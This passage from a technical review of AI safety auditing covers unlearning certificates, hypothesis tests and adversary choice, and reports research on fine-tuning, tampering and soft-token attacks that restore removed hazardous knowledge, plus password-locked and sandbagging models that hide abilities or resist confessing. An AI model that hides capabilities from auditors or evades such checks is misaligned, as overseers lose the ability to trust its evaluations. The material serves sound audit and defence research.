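and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. R is the reference algorithm, and published definitions differ about it. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues give, R has to be the original training algorithm. In the version that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, it is enough that some suitable R exists.

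An unlearning algorithm that discarded the model and returned random weights would satisfy the second version with ε = 0, because R could return random weights too. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) closes a similar loophole by also requiring the algorithm to leave the model nearly unchanged when asked to forget nothing.

The definition also has a trade-off-curve version. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, imagine an adversary who receives a model and tests the null hypothesis that it came from retraining against the alternative that it came from unlearning. (The auditor's own null hypothesis is still that the certificate is correct.) Let T(α) be the lowest Type II error rate that any such test can achieve at a Type I error rate of α. The certificate is a curve f, and it holds if

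T(α) ≥ f(α) for every α between 0 and 1

for every forget set up to an agreed size, and also with the two hypotheses swapped. Pandey and colleagues require this with high probability over the draw of the training data. They add a separate accuracy condition, since pure noise would otherwise pass. Their preferred curve is the Gaussian one,

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. At μ = 1, an adversary who tests at the 5% level recognises an unlearned model at most 26% of the time. The limit under ε = 1 and δ = 0 is 13.6%. Pandey and colleagues write ε for the parameter called μ here, so two certificates that both state "ε = 1" may promise different things.

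These certificates keep most of the properties that auditors like about differential privacy. They cover every test that anyone could run on the unlearned model. They also hold under post-processing, so nothing computed from the unlearned model, including any fine-tuned version of it, can be easier to distinguish than the model itself.

Guarantees weaken under composition, which means combining several guarantees or releases. If two unlearned models are each within ε of the same retrained model, they are within 2ε of each other when δ = 0. A positive δ grows to (1 + e^ε)δ, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues warn can be too large for their audit to use.

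The certificate also covers only the unlearned model on its own. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning to infer or even reconstruct the deleted examples. If the original weights were once public, anyone who kept a copy could try such an attack.

Differential privacy gives a certificate for deleting a single record, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the standard bound grows to kε for k records. For a model trained with ε = 0.1 and a forget set of 1,000 records, the bound would be 100, which is too large to be useful.

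### Does matching a retrained model show that a capability is gone?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model does not stop a user from reintroducing it in a prompt. Suppose a developer removes every mention of tigers from a model but keeps cats, zebras, stripes and large animals. A user can tell the model that a certain animal is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove stripes and size as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras. A model retrained without the tiger data has the same weakness, so no unlearning method that aims to match retraining can avoid it.

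The argument combines two mechanisms, and the evidence for them differs. One is that a model can work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed texts that a model could complete word for word and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, so most of the 40% probably came from near-copies left in the data. Some of the remaining texts were simple patterns such as counting. The experiment shows how hard it is to list everything that belongs in a forget set, but it is much weaker evidence that models can deduce dangerous knowledge from harmless facts.

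The other mechanism is for the user to supply the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so this mostly shows that the models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who can look up the text may not gain much from a model that repeats it. The danger would be greater if the model could combine the text with other knowledge the user lacked.

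A toy model from Rosati and colleagues shows that a model can learn a hazardous capability in one step of gradient descent even if no hazardous data was used to build it. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, a value set without any hazardous data, so the model always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

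Matching a retrained model is still informative if someone also tests the retrained model. Let S be the set of models that a given attack can push above the capability ceiling. Suppose that ε = 1, δ is negligible, and retraining produces a model in S 2% of the time. The definition limits the unlearned model's chance of being in S to 5.4% (2.7 × 2%). But if every retrained model is in S, the same inequality with the two models swapped implies that the unlearned model is in S at least 37% of the time. In that case, a valid certificate would be evidence *against* the claim that the capability is gone.

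### Removing a whole distribution

A developer who wants to remove a capability needs the more demanding reference that Triantafillou and colleagues propose, a model retrained without F*. F* is the full set of training examples of the unwanted behaviour, but the unlearning algorithm still receives only the forget set F. If F contains all of F*, the task is the same as ordinary data removal.

However, F* may be impossible to identify. A sample of toxic comments does not determine which other comments count as toxic, and Triantafillou and colleagues accept that some general abilities have no natural F*. Their example is edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any picture.

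Another approach treats the unwanted material as a probability distribution, p₁, and the material worth keeping as another, p₂. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) asks for an edited data distribution p that satisfies

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both conditions are needed, since deleting everything would satisfy the first.

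Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restate this as a pair of hypothesis tests. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted data as two benchmark distributions are to tell from each other, and at least as hard to tell from the wanted data as a second benchmark pair. For example, the benchmarks could be bell curves whose centres are 2 standard deviations apart for removal and 0.5 apart for preservation. The best possible test would then have a true-positive rate at least 68 percentage points above its false-positive rate for unwanted data, and at most 20 points above it for wanted data. A developer who edits text and images separately can multiply the distributions together to get a guarantee for the pair, provided the text and images are independent.

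However, both definitions describe only the training data. To meet them, a developer has to show that the edited data looks unlike the unwanted material, but does not have to show what a model trained on that data can do or quickly learn.

### A ceiling on capability after an attack

The rewritten biology claim has this form. Rosati and colleagues express the same idea by counting the training steps a given attack needs to bring the model's average error on the forbidden task below a threshold. A certificate is then a lower limit on that number that holds for every attack in a stated family. The claim that no permitted attack succeeds within 10,000 steps is a certificate with a lower limit of 10,000.

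The claim covers all adversaries within the budget and no others. Like a privacy auditor, the auditor can use any attack within that budget, including one the developer never thought of.

The claim does not hold under arbitrary post-processing, because fine-tuning is a form of post-processing and can bring a capability back. After permitted fine-tuning, the claim still covers the model for the remaining steps. Suppose the claim holds for 10,000 steps and a hospital uses 4,000 of them to adapt the model to its own records. If the claim permits that training, the adapted model is still covered for another 6,000 steps.

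Resistance to two attacks separately also does not imply resistance to both combined. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, data filtering resisted long fine-tuning attacks (a result that Rosati and colleagues dispute), and circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous texts supplied in the prompt. But no model in the same experiments resisted both attacks together, even with both safeguards. A developer who wants to claim protection against combined attacks has to state that claim separately and test it.

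### A floor on refusals after fine-tuning

A refutable safety claim might read, "After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 harmless examples, the model still refuses at least 95% of a fixed pool of harmful requests and answers at least 90% of a pool of harmless ones." Rosati and colleagues' definition applies here if the auditor counts the updates needed to push the refusal rate below 95%.

Limiting the adversary to harmless examples can still be a severe test. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The result may not transfer exactly to refusal training, which is a different method, but a developer who expects customers to adapt a model should state whether the floor still holds after harmless fine-tuning.

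The condition about harmless requests is needed because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. The claim also needs a rule for scoring gibberish. If fine-tuning has damaged a model so badly that it answers harmful requests with gibberish, it neither refuses nor helps, and an auditor who counts only explicit refusals as safe would report a safety failure.

The floor covers only the stated kinds of fine-tuning and requests, and it does not protect against post-processing of the model or its answers. Further training can erode refusals. Users can also split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts and assemble the replies, which Shumailov and colleagues call a mosaic attack.

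Refusal guarantees still compose to a limited extent. If every request has at least a 99% chance of refusal, the chance that the model answers at least one of 50 requests is at most 50%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. At 100 requests the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. The 99% minimum must hold for each request, since a pool with a 99% average could still include one request that the model always answers.

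### Who has to prove what

So far the null hypothesis has been that the claim is true, so the auditor has to show that it fails. The alternative is to assume the claim is false and make the developer show that it holds. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, where the null hypothesis is that a new drug is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. An equivalence test is the two-sided version, in which the developer must show that the difference is within the margin in both directions. Both need a margin because no finite amount of data can show that two things are exactly equal.

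Suppose the claimed ceiling on the biology model's accuracy is 30%. After the strongest attack an auditor can find, the model answers 54 of 200 randomly drawn questions correctly, or 27%.

- If the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at most 30%, the data give no reason to reject it. The claim stands.
- If the null hypothesis is that the true rate is above 30%, the developer has to reject it and can't. A model with a true rate of 30% would get 54 or fewer right about 20% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit. The developer has not shown that the model is safe.

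With 234 correct answers out of 868, also 27%, that probability falls to about 3%, and the developer succeeds. This gives an honest developer a reason to run a larger test, whereas under the first null hypothesis a developer who wants to pass is better off with a small one.

In some unlearning research, a weaker test already makes a method more likely to pass. TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, compares an unlearned model's answers with those of a model trained only on the retain set, and treats a high p-value, which means the test failed to find a difference, as successful forgetting. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* points out that the p-value measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Every method in its comparison did worse when the forget set was five times larger.

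Papers even differ on the p-value needed to pass. Lizzo and Heck require a p-value above 0.1, while *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* gives the threshold as 0.05. An unlearning method called FLAT scored between 0.069 and 0.084 on the three models that Lizzo and Heck report, so it fails at 0.1 but passes at 0.05. With an equivalence test, an auditor would instead state the largest acceptable difference and need enough data to rule out anything larger.

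An audit could presume the claim true because an accusation can harm the developer and because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim about every adversary. It could instead presume the claim false because the developer usually has better access to the model and more money for testing. The errors also have different consequences. If the null hypothesis is that the claim is false, a Type I error means approving a model that doesn't meet its claim, and nobody can recall open weights after release.

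But with the burden of proof shifted, the audit still needs a good adversary. The developer who got 234 of 868 has shown that one attack stays below the ceiling, while the claim covers every permitted attack. A proof that used a weak attack would be easy and provide almost no evidence for the claim. The second null hypothesis therefore suits a release decision based on a named set of attacks, and the first suits a claim about all attacks within a budget. An auditor can also test both on the same data and report the claim as refuted, established for the attacks tried, or undecided, as the 200-question result would be.

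## Choosing the adversary and checking that it is fair

Even when a claim covers every attack within a budget, the auditor must choose which attacks to run. If the adversary is too weak, a false claim will pass the audit. If it goes beyond what the claim covers, or supplies the knowledge it was supposed to find, the auditor may wrongly accuse an honest developer. Most tests of unlearning err toward weak adversaries. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that the standard benchmarks still use only direct questions about the forget set, with no attempt to force the information out.

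### Access

| Access | What the adversary can do | Whom the claim must cover for a success to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the replies | Ordinary users |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model finds each possible reply | Users who can see these probabilities |
| Activations | Read or alter the model's internal calculations as it runs | People who run the model themselves |
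| Weights | Fine-tune the model or edit it directly | People who have the weights, or customers whose fine-tuning service allows the same attack |

An audit's adversary may be stronger than a realistic attacker only if the claim covers attackers that strong. A claim of differential privacy covers white-box attacks, but most safety claims are narrower. Suppose a developer claims that users of a chatbot can't get it to explain how to grow a certain pathogen. An auditor who fine-tunes the weights and then gets the explanation hasn't refuted this, because users don't have the weights. If the developer publishes the weights and makes the same claim about anyone who downloads them, the same experiment refutes it.

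The choice of adversary also depends on the kind of claim. A model might never produce a deleted phone number but still assign it a much higher probability than other numbers. If a model that was never trained on the number doesn't do this, the auditor has evidence against a claim that the data is gone, but not against a claim that users can't extract the number.

More access doesn't always make an adversary more effective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and had an AI agent investigate each model. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse on average with tools for reading or altering activations than with ordinary conversation alone. Some of the tools gave it false leads. If an auditor with full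 access finds nothing, the reason may be that they used that access poorly.

### Knowledge, budget and adaptation

The adversary may know nothing about the defence or may know the method, the data and the code. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, studied two models that had unlearned hazardous biology, one from multiple-choice questions and the other from full texts. They fine-tuned each model on related biology material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning, so an auditor who doesn't know that format could overestimate how hard the knowledge is to restore. Developers often publish their methods, and staff can leak them, so the auditor should be allowed to know the method unless the claim is limited to attackers who don't.

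An attack that exceeds the claimed budget doesn't refute the guarantee, so it's worth looking for the successful attack that needs the fewest resources, as well as the most dramatic one. The budget also has to count every configuration tried. Trying a hundred variants and keeping the best is feasible for an attacker who holds the weights, but not for one whose account the developer will suspend after a few suspicious requests.

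The last choice is whether the adversary adapts. A fixed adversary runs a list of attacks chosen in advance, while an adaptive one studies the defence, sees which attacks failed and tries others. Fixed lists make it easy to compare models, but developers can train against them. The TAR defence, for example, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. If an auditor then tests the model with similar attacks, a good result is weak evidence that it resists other kinds.

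Research from 2026 suggests that models defended against fine-tuning can still be seriously vulnerable to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence against fine-tuning with attacks that involved no training, and the rate of harmful answers rose from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes similar weaknesses in three open-weight models and recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a toolkit for broader testing, which its developers used to run nine tampering attacks on 21 models. These results don't refute a claim that is explicitly limited to fine-tuning, but such a claim isn't very reassuring once the weights are public.

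An auditor who adapts has to run the final test on fresh data, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

### Tampering compared with prompting

How much the choice of access matters is clearest in an experiment by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. With one public model, this gave 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with activations or weights. Here is the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from some of the methods:

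| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only prompts would have found that circuit breaking kept the model near chance. But tampering restored almost all of the lost accuracy. TAR resisted tampering best, but it badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of open-ended conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original.

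The fine-tuning attacks also used little compute and data, at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then ran a prompt attack that the rest of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The success of gentler tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated with the success of prompt attacks, though less strongly with AISI's. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

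These 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all come from one original model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. In a parallel experiment on nine models, most tuned to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but there were too few models to establish a reliable correlation.

Che and colleagues compare tampering to testing a building under a heavier load than it will ever carry. If fine-tuning can't restore an ability, the auditor has some reason to expect that unknown prompts won't either. But if fine-tuning does restore it, as it does with circuit breaking, the claim that prompts can't elicit the ability may still be true.

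### A developer as the adversary

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI attacked it to test whether an attacker could fine-tune it to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines this level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already found that the default model stayed below High.

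*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who has technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The team gave this adversary OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good answers. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to do as well as possible at biology with web browsing and at hacking competitions.

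Wallace and colleagues compared the attacked model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from other developers. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the attacked model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on the hacking competitions, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

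The adversary was much stronger than the few fine-tuning steps common in academic tests, so its failure to match o3 on most tests is fairly good evidence. But a stronger adversary was possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous texts filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it is. This strengthens their conclusion about added risk but doesn't help establish the absolute risk.

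The study has no published threshold. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the methods, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't say what result would have refuted the claim.

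Comparison with o3 is an imperfect substitute for a threshold. METR points out that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth, which tested finding errors in laboratory protocols. Like o3, the attacked model fell short of the experts on that test. METR's own review was narrow. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication.

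### Attacks that supply the answer

An adversary can also be so strong that its success is meaningless. Language models turn each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. A user can normally supply only the lists that correspond to real tokens, but someone with the weights can feed in any list. Such a list is called a soft token, and an adversary can adjust it until the model produces a chosen text.

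Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried this on TOFU's facts about fictitious authors. They trained two Llama models on the facts, applied seven unlearning methods, and counted how many soft tokens it took to get each fact out. If unlearning had worked, extraction should have become harder. They also attacked the original models, which had never seen the facts:

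| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though on its own this is weak evidence because the number of tokens varied a lot from fact to fact. Chen, Xu and colleagues then used the attack to produce strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear in no training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

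The text must therefore have come from the soft tokens, which have more than enough capacity to hold it. A string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits of information (150 × log₂ 94). One soft token for these models is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at the usual precision. The adversary also has to know the target text to adjust the token, so a successful attack doesn't show whether the model knew the fact.

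Attacks made of ordinary words can carry less information, but they too might supply the answers instead of drawing them out of the model. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that put 100 optimised tokens in front of each WMDP biology question and reached nearly 55% accuracy. They estimate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and that specifying the right option for 55% of the questions takes about 1,430. The answers could therefore have fitted in the prompt, but the attackers used fewer than ten questions to build it, and it's hard to see how it could have contained the answers to more than a thousand others.

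Their follow-up experiment is better evidence, though still ambiguous. They trained a small model until it had memorised the test, built a prompt by attacking that model, and gave the prompt to an ordinary copy. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried some information from the trained model, but the ordinary copy had never unlearned any biology, so part of the gain may have come from the prompt helping it use what it already knew.

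Che and colleagues guarded against this problem by requiring each attack to work on any question, so that nobody could build it around a particular answer. This precaution is sensible, but a model can still learn the subject from fine-tuning.

### Control models

The better remedy is to run the same attack on a control model that never had the knowledge. Let s be the probability that an attack recovers a fact from a model that has retained it, and f the probability that it recovers the fact from a model that never had it. By Bayes' rule,

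odds of retention after a success = odds before × s/f

With soft tokens, s and f are both close to 1, so a success barely changes the odds. The ratio s/f is the same as TPR/FPR in a privacy audit, where the models trained without the example serve as the control.

An auditor has to measure f, because it can't be deduced from the attack, and must use the same training data, steps and number of attempts. In an invented example, an unlearned model answers 120 of 200 questions about the forget set (60%) after an attack, and the control model answers 90 (45%) after the same attack. The evidence of retained knowledge is the difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25, not the 60% score alone. If the control had also answered 120, there would be no such evidence.

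Feng and colleagues found a case where a control was needed. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU facts existed, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about other fictitious authors rose significantly. It couldn't have remembered facts about them, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

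A control is easy to find for invented facts, because any model that predates them will work. Finding one for dangerous capabilities is harder, since few large models have been trained without the relevant texts. An auditor may have to use a smaller model trained on filtered data, and then can't be sure whether a difference in relearning comes from retained knowledge or from model size.

A control is essential when the claim is about what the model still contains, but not when the claim is only that accuracy after an attack stays below some level. Feng and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, an "injection budget" that limits how much information an attack may add, though they admit that their ways of measuring it are rough.

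### Testing the adversary on planted failures

Testing an adversary on a control model that lacks the knowledge shows whether it reports failures that aren't real. To check whether it misses real ones, the auditor needs models that are known to have failed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained such models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The model's performance with the password proves that it has the ability, which the adversary must then elicit without the password.

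Fine-tuning was often very good at recovering hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, they still recovered most of the ability in many cases. But this worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model too weak to find correct solutions by chance. An audit therefore has to measure an adversary's power for the particular task and resources.

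The share of planted failures that the adversary uncovers estimates its power. If it uncovers 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. Small samples are much less informative. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three that were honest, and another team tried to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration restored the hidden ability in both models that had one, although for one of them the researchers learned this only after the game. With two out of two, the 95% interval for power extends down to 16%.

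The game also measured false accusations, which were common. Without permission to train the models, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three honest models. With training allowed, it classified two correctly. Fine-tuning had raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, which looked like a hidden ability. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

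An attack can find a real failure and still make it look larger than it is. One password-locked model gained about 35 percentage points on a hacking test after one demonstration, but only 13 points when given the password.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports, from a study of 33 models, that training on one narrow behaviour leaves unrealistically strong traces in a model's activations. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, small models that were password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own, but they also note that deliberate training can make a failure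 harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

Planted failures are still useful despite this objection. If they are easier to find than natural failures, the share an adversary uncovers is an upper limit on its power against natural ones. An adversary that misses many planted failures is therefore unfit for an audit, but finding them all passes only a minimum test.

Auditors can also make the test harder by planting failures in several ways and reporting each result separately. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, the most successful tool identified 58% of the planted behaviours overall. It identified 87% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind, the average across all tools was 22%. Every model had a planted behaviour,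 so these figures don't measure false accusations. An auditor who tested only the easiest group would have greatly overestimated the tool. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests another improvement, mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training that plants the failure.

Planted failures remain the usual way to test such methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) uses an ordinary password-locked model and a second one with circuit breaking added to make the hidden ability harder to recover. The researchers did not use the password to tune their method, because an auditor who knew the password would not need the method.

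## How many prompts, training runs and attacks an audit needs

An audit can miss a false claim because the adversary never reaches the failure, or because it produces too few failures for the auditor to rule out luck. Power is therefore roughly a product:

power = P(the adversary reaches the failure) × P(the statistics register it, once reached)

Suppose an adversary uncovers 40% of planted failures, and the statistical test has a 95% chance of registering a failure that the adversary has reached. If real failures are no harder to find, the power is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. (It is really a little higher, because an audit that misses the failure can still reject the claim by luck.)

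A pass from this audit is weak evidence that the claim is true. A false claim passes 62% of the time, and a true one passes 95% of the time at a 5% Type I error. If the auditor initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being false, the chance after a pass is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.95), or about 39%.

More prompts would barely change this. Even with no statistical misses, the power would rise only to 40%, and a pass would still leave the chance at about 39%. An adversary that reached 80% of failures would lower it to 20%. An auditor in this position should spend any remaining money on better attacks.

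*Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) divides privacy audits in the same way. The auditor has to find the two datasets on which an algorithm leaks most, then test whether the guarantee holds for them. The paper's method covers only the test, which has more power when the datasets are well chosen.

Repeating an attack can help, but only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes q₁ for the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ for the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent attempts that all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

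[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

As with soft tokens, a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack informative. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed attempt divides the odds by nine, but if q₀ is 0.85 instead, five failed attempts together divide them by less than eight.

Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as an attempt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the previous answer, has made one attempt. A second attempt requires starting again with a different person or random seed. Even that won't help if this kind of attack can't expose the failure.

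### What a clean result shows

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. (This is the Clopper-Pearson limit from privacy audits, in the case of zero failures.) No failure in 300 prompts therefore bounds the rate near 1%. Rarer failures need proportionally more prompts:

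| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these figures with eight widely used safety benchmarks. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a test with no failures can bound the failure rate at 0.14%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. A claim of at least 95% refusals needs only 59 prompts without a failure to support it, but a claim about catastrophic answers might need a failure-rate bound thousands of times lower.

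The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts gives no bound on the failure rate under another, unless the auditor can show that the two are related. An attacker will look for prompts that the benchmark lacks.

Published zeros often come without the information needed to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected claims from several developers. OpenAI's count came from repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic's from tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's, in its Gemini report, from tasks with between 5 and 30 attempts each. None of these counts can go directly into the formula above. A figure of 0% with no denominator is even less useful, since it might be rounded.

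Developers who have both the original and the fine-tuned model may be able to estimate rare failures more cheaply. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the change that safety fine-tuning made to the probability of each next token. They reverse this change, and keep going past the original model until the failure is common enough to count:

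log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_tuned) + constant

The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original is at α = 0. The method measures the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm at some higher α, then extrapolates along that slope to α = −1.

In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand ordinary samples usually contained no failures, but at α = 4.5 the model failed in 124 of 1,024 samples. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled samples.

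This is a big saving, but the result is an estimate, not an upper bound. It assumes the slope stays about the same all the way down, and it covers only one specified failure on given prompts. An auditor could use it to decide whether to run a full test, but a refutation should rest on failures of the actual model.

### How many questions for an accuracy claim

A claim that a model has lost a capability usually concerns accuracy, so the auditor has to distinguish two rates that are both well above zero. Let p₀ be the accuracy under the claim and p₁ the accuracy that the auditor wants to detect. For a one-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power, the number of independent questions is about

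n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

An auditor needs about 480 questions to distinguish 30% accuracy from the 25% expected by chance. Distinguishing 27% from 25% takes about 2,950, because the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. With the 868 screened biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, an auditor could reliably distinguish an accuracy of about 28.7% from chance. The biology claim rewritten earlier sets a ceiling of 30%, and an auditor would need about 530 questions to detect a violation if the true accuracy were 35%.

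Comparing the model with a control model takes more data, since both scores are uncertain. The auditor can recover some of the loss by asking both models the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a two-sided test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. V is smaller when both models tend to score low on the same questions. In Miller's example, V is 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 970 questions.

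That example assumes the auditor can see the probability each model gives to the correct answer. If the auditor sees only one sampled answer per question, V rises to 4/9 under Miller's assumptions, and the same test needs about 3,900 questions. Sampling several answers per question helps up to a point. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

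### What counts as one observation

All of these figures assume independent observations. Miller found that the usual error bars on one reading test were about a third of their proper size because the test asks many questions about each passage. Safety benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same request, which causes the same problem.

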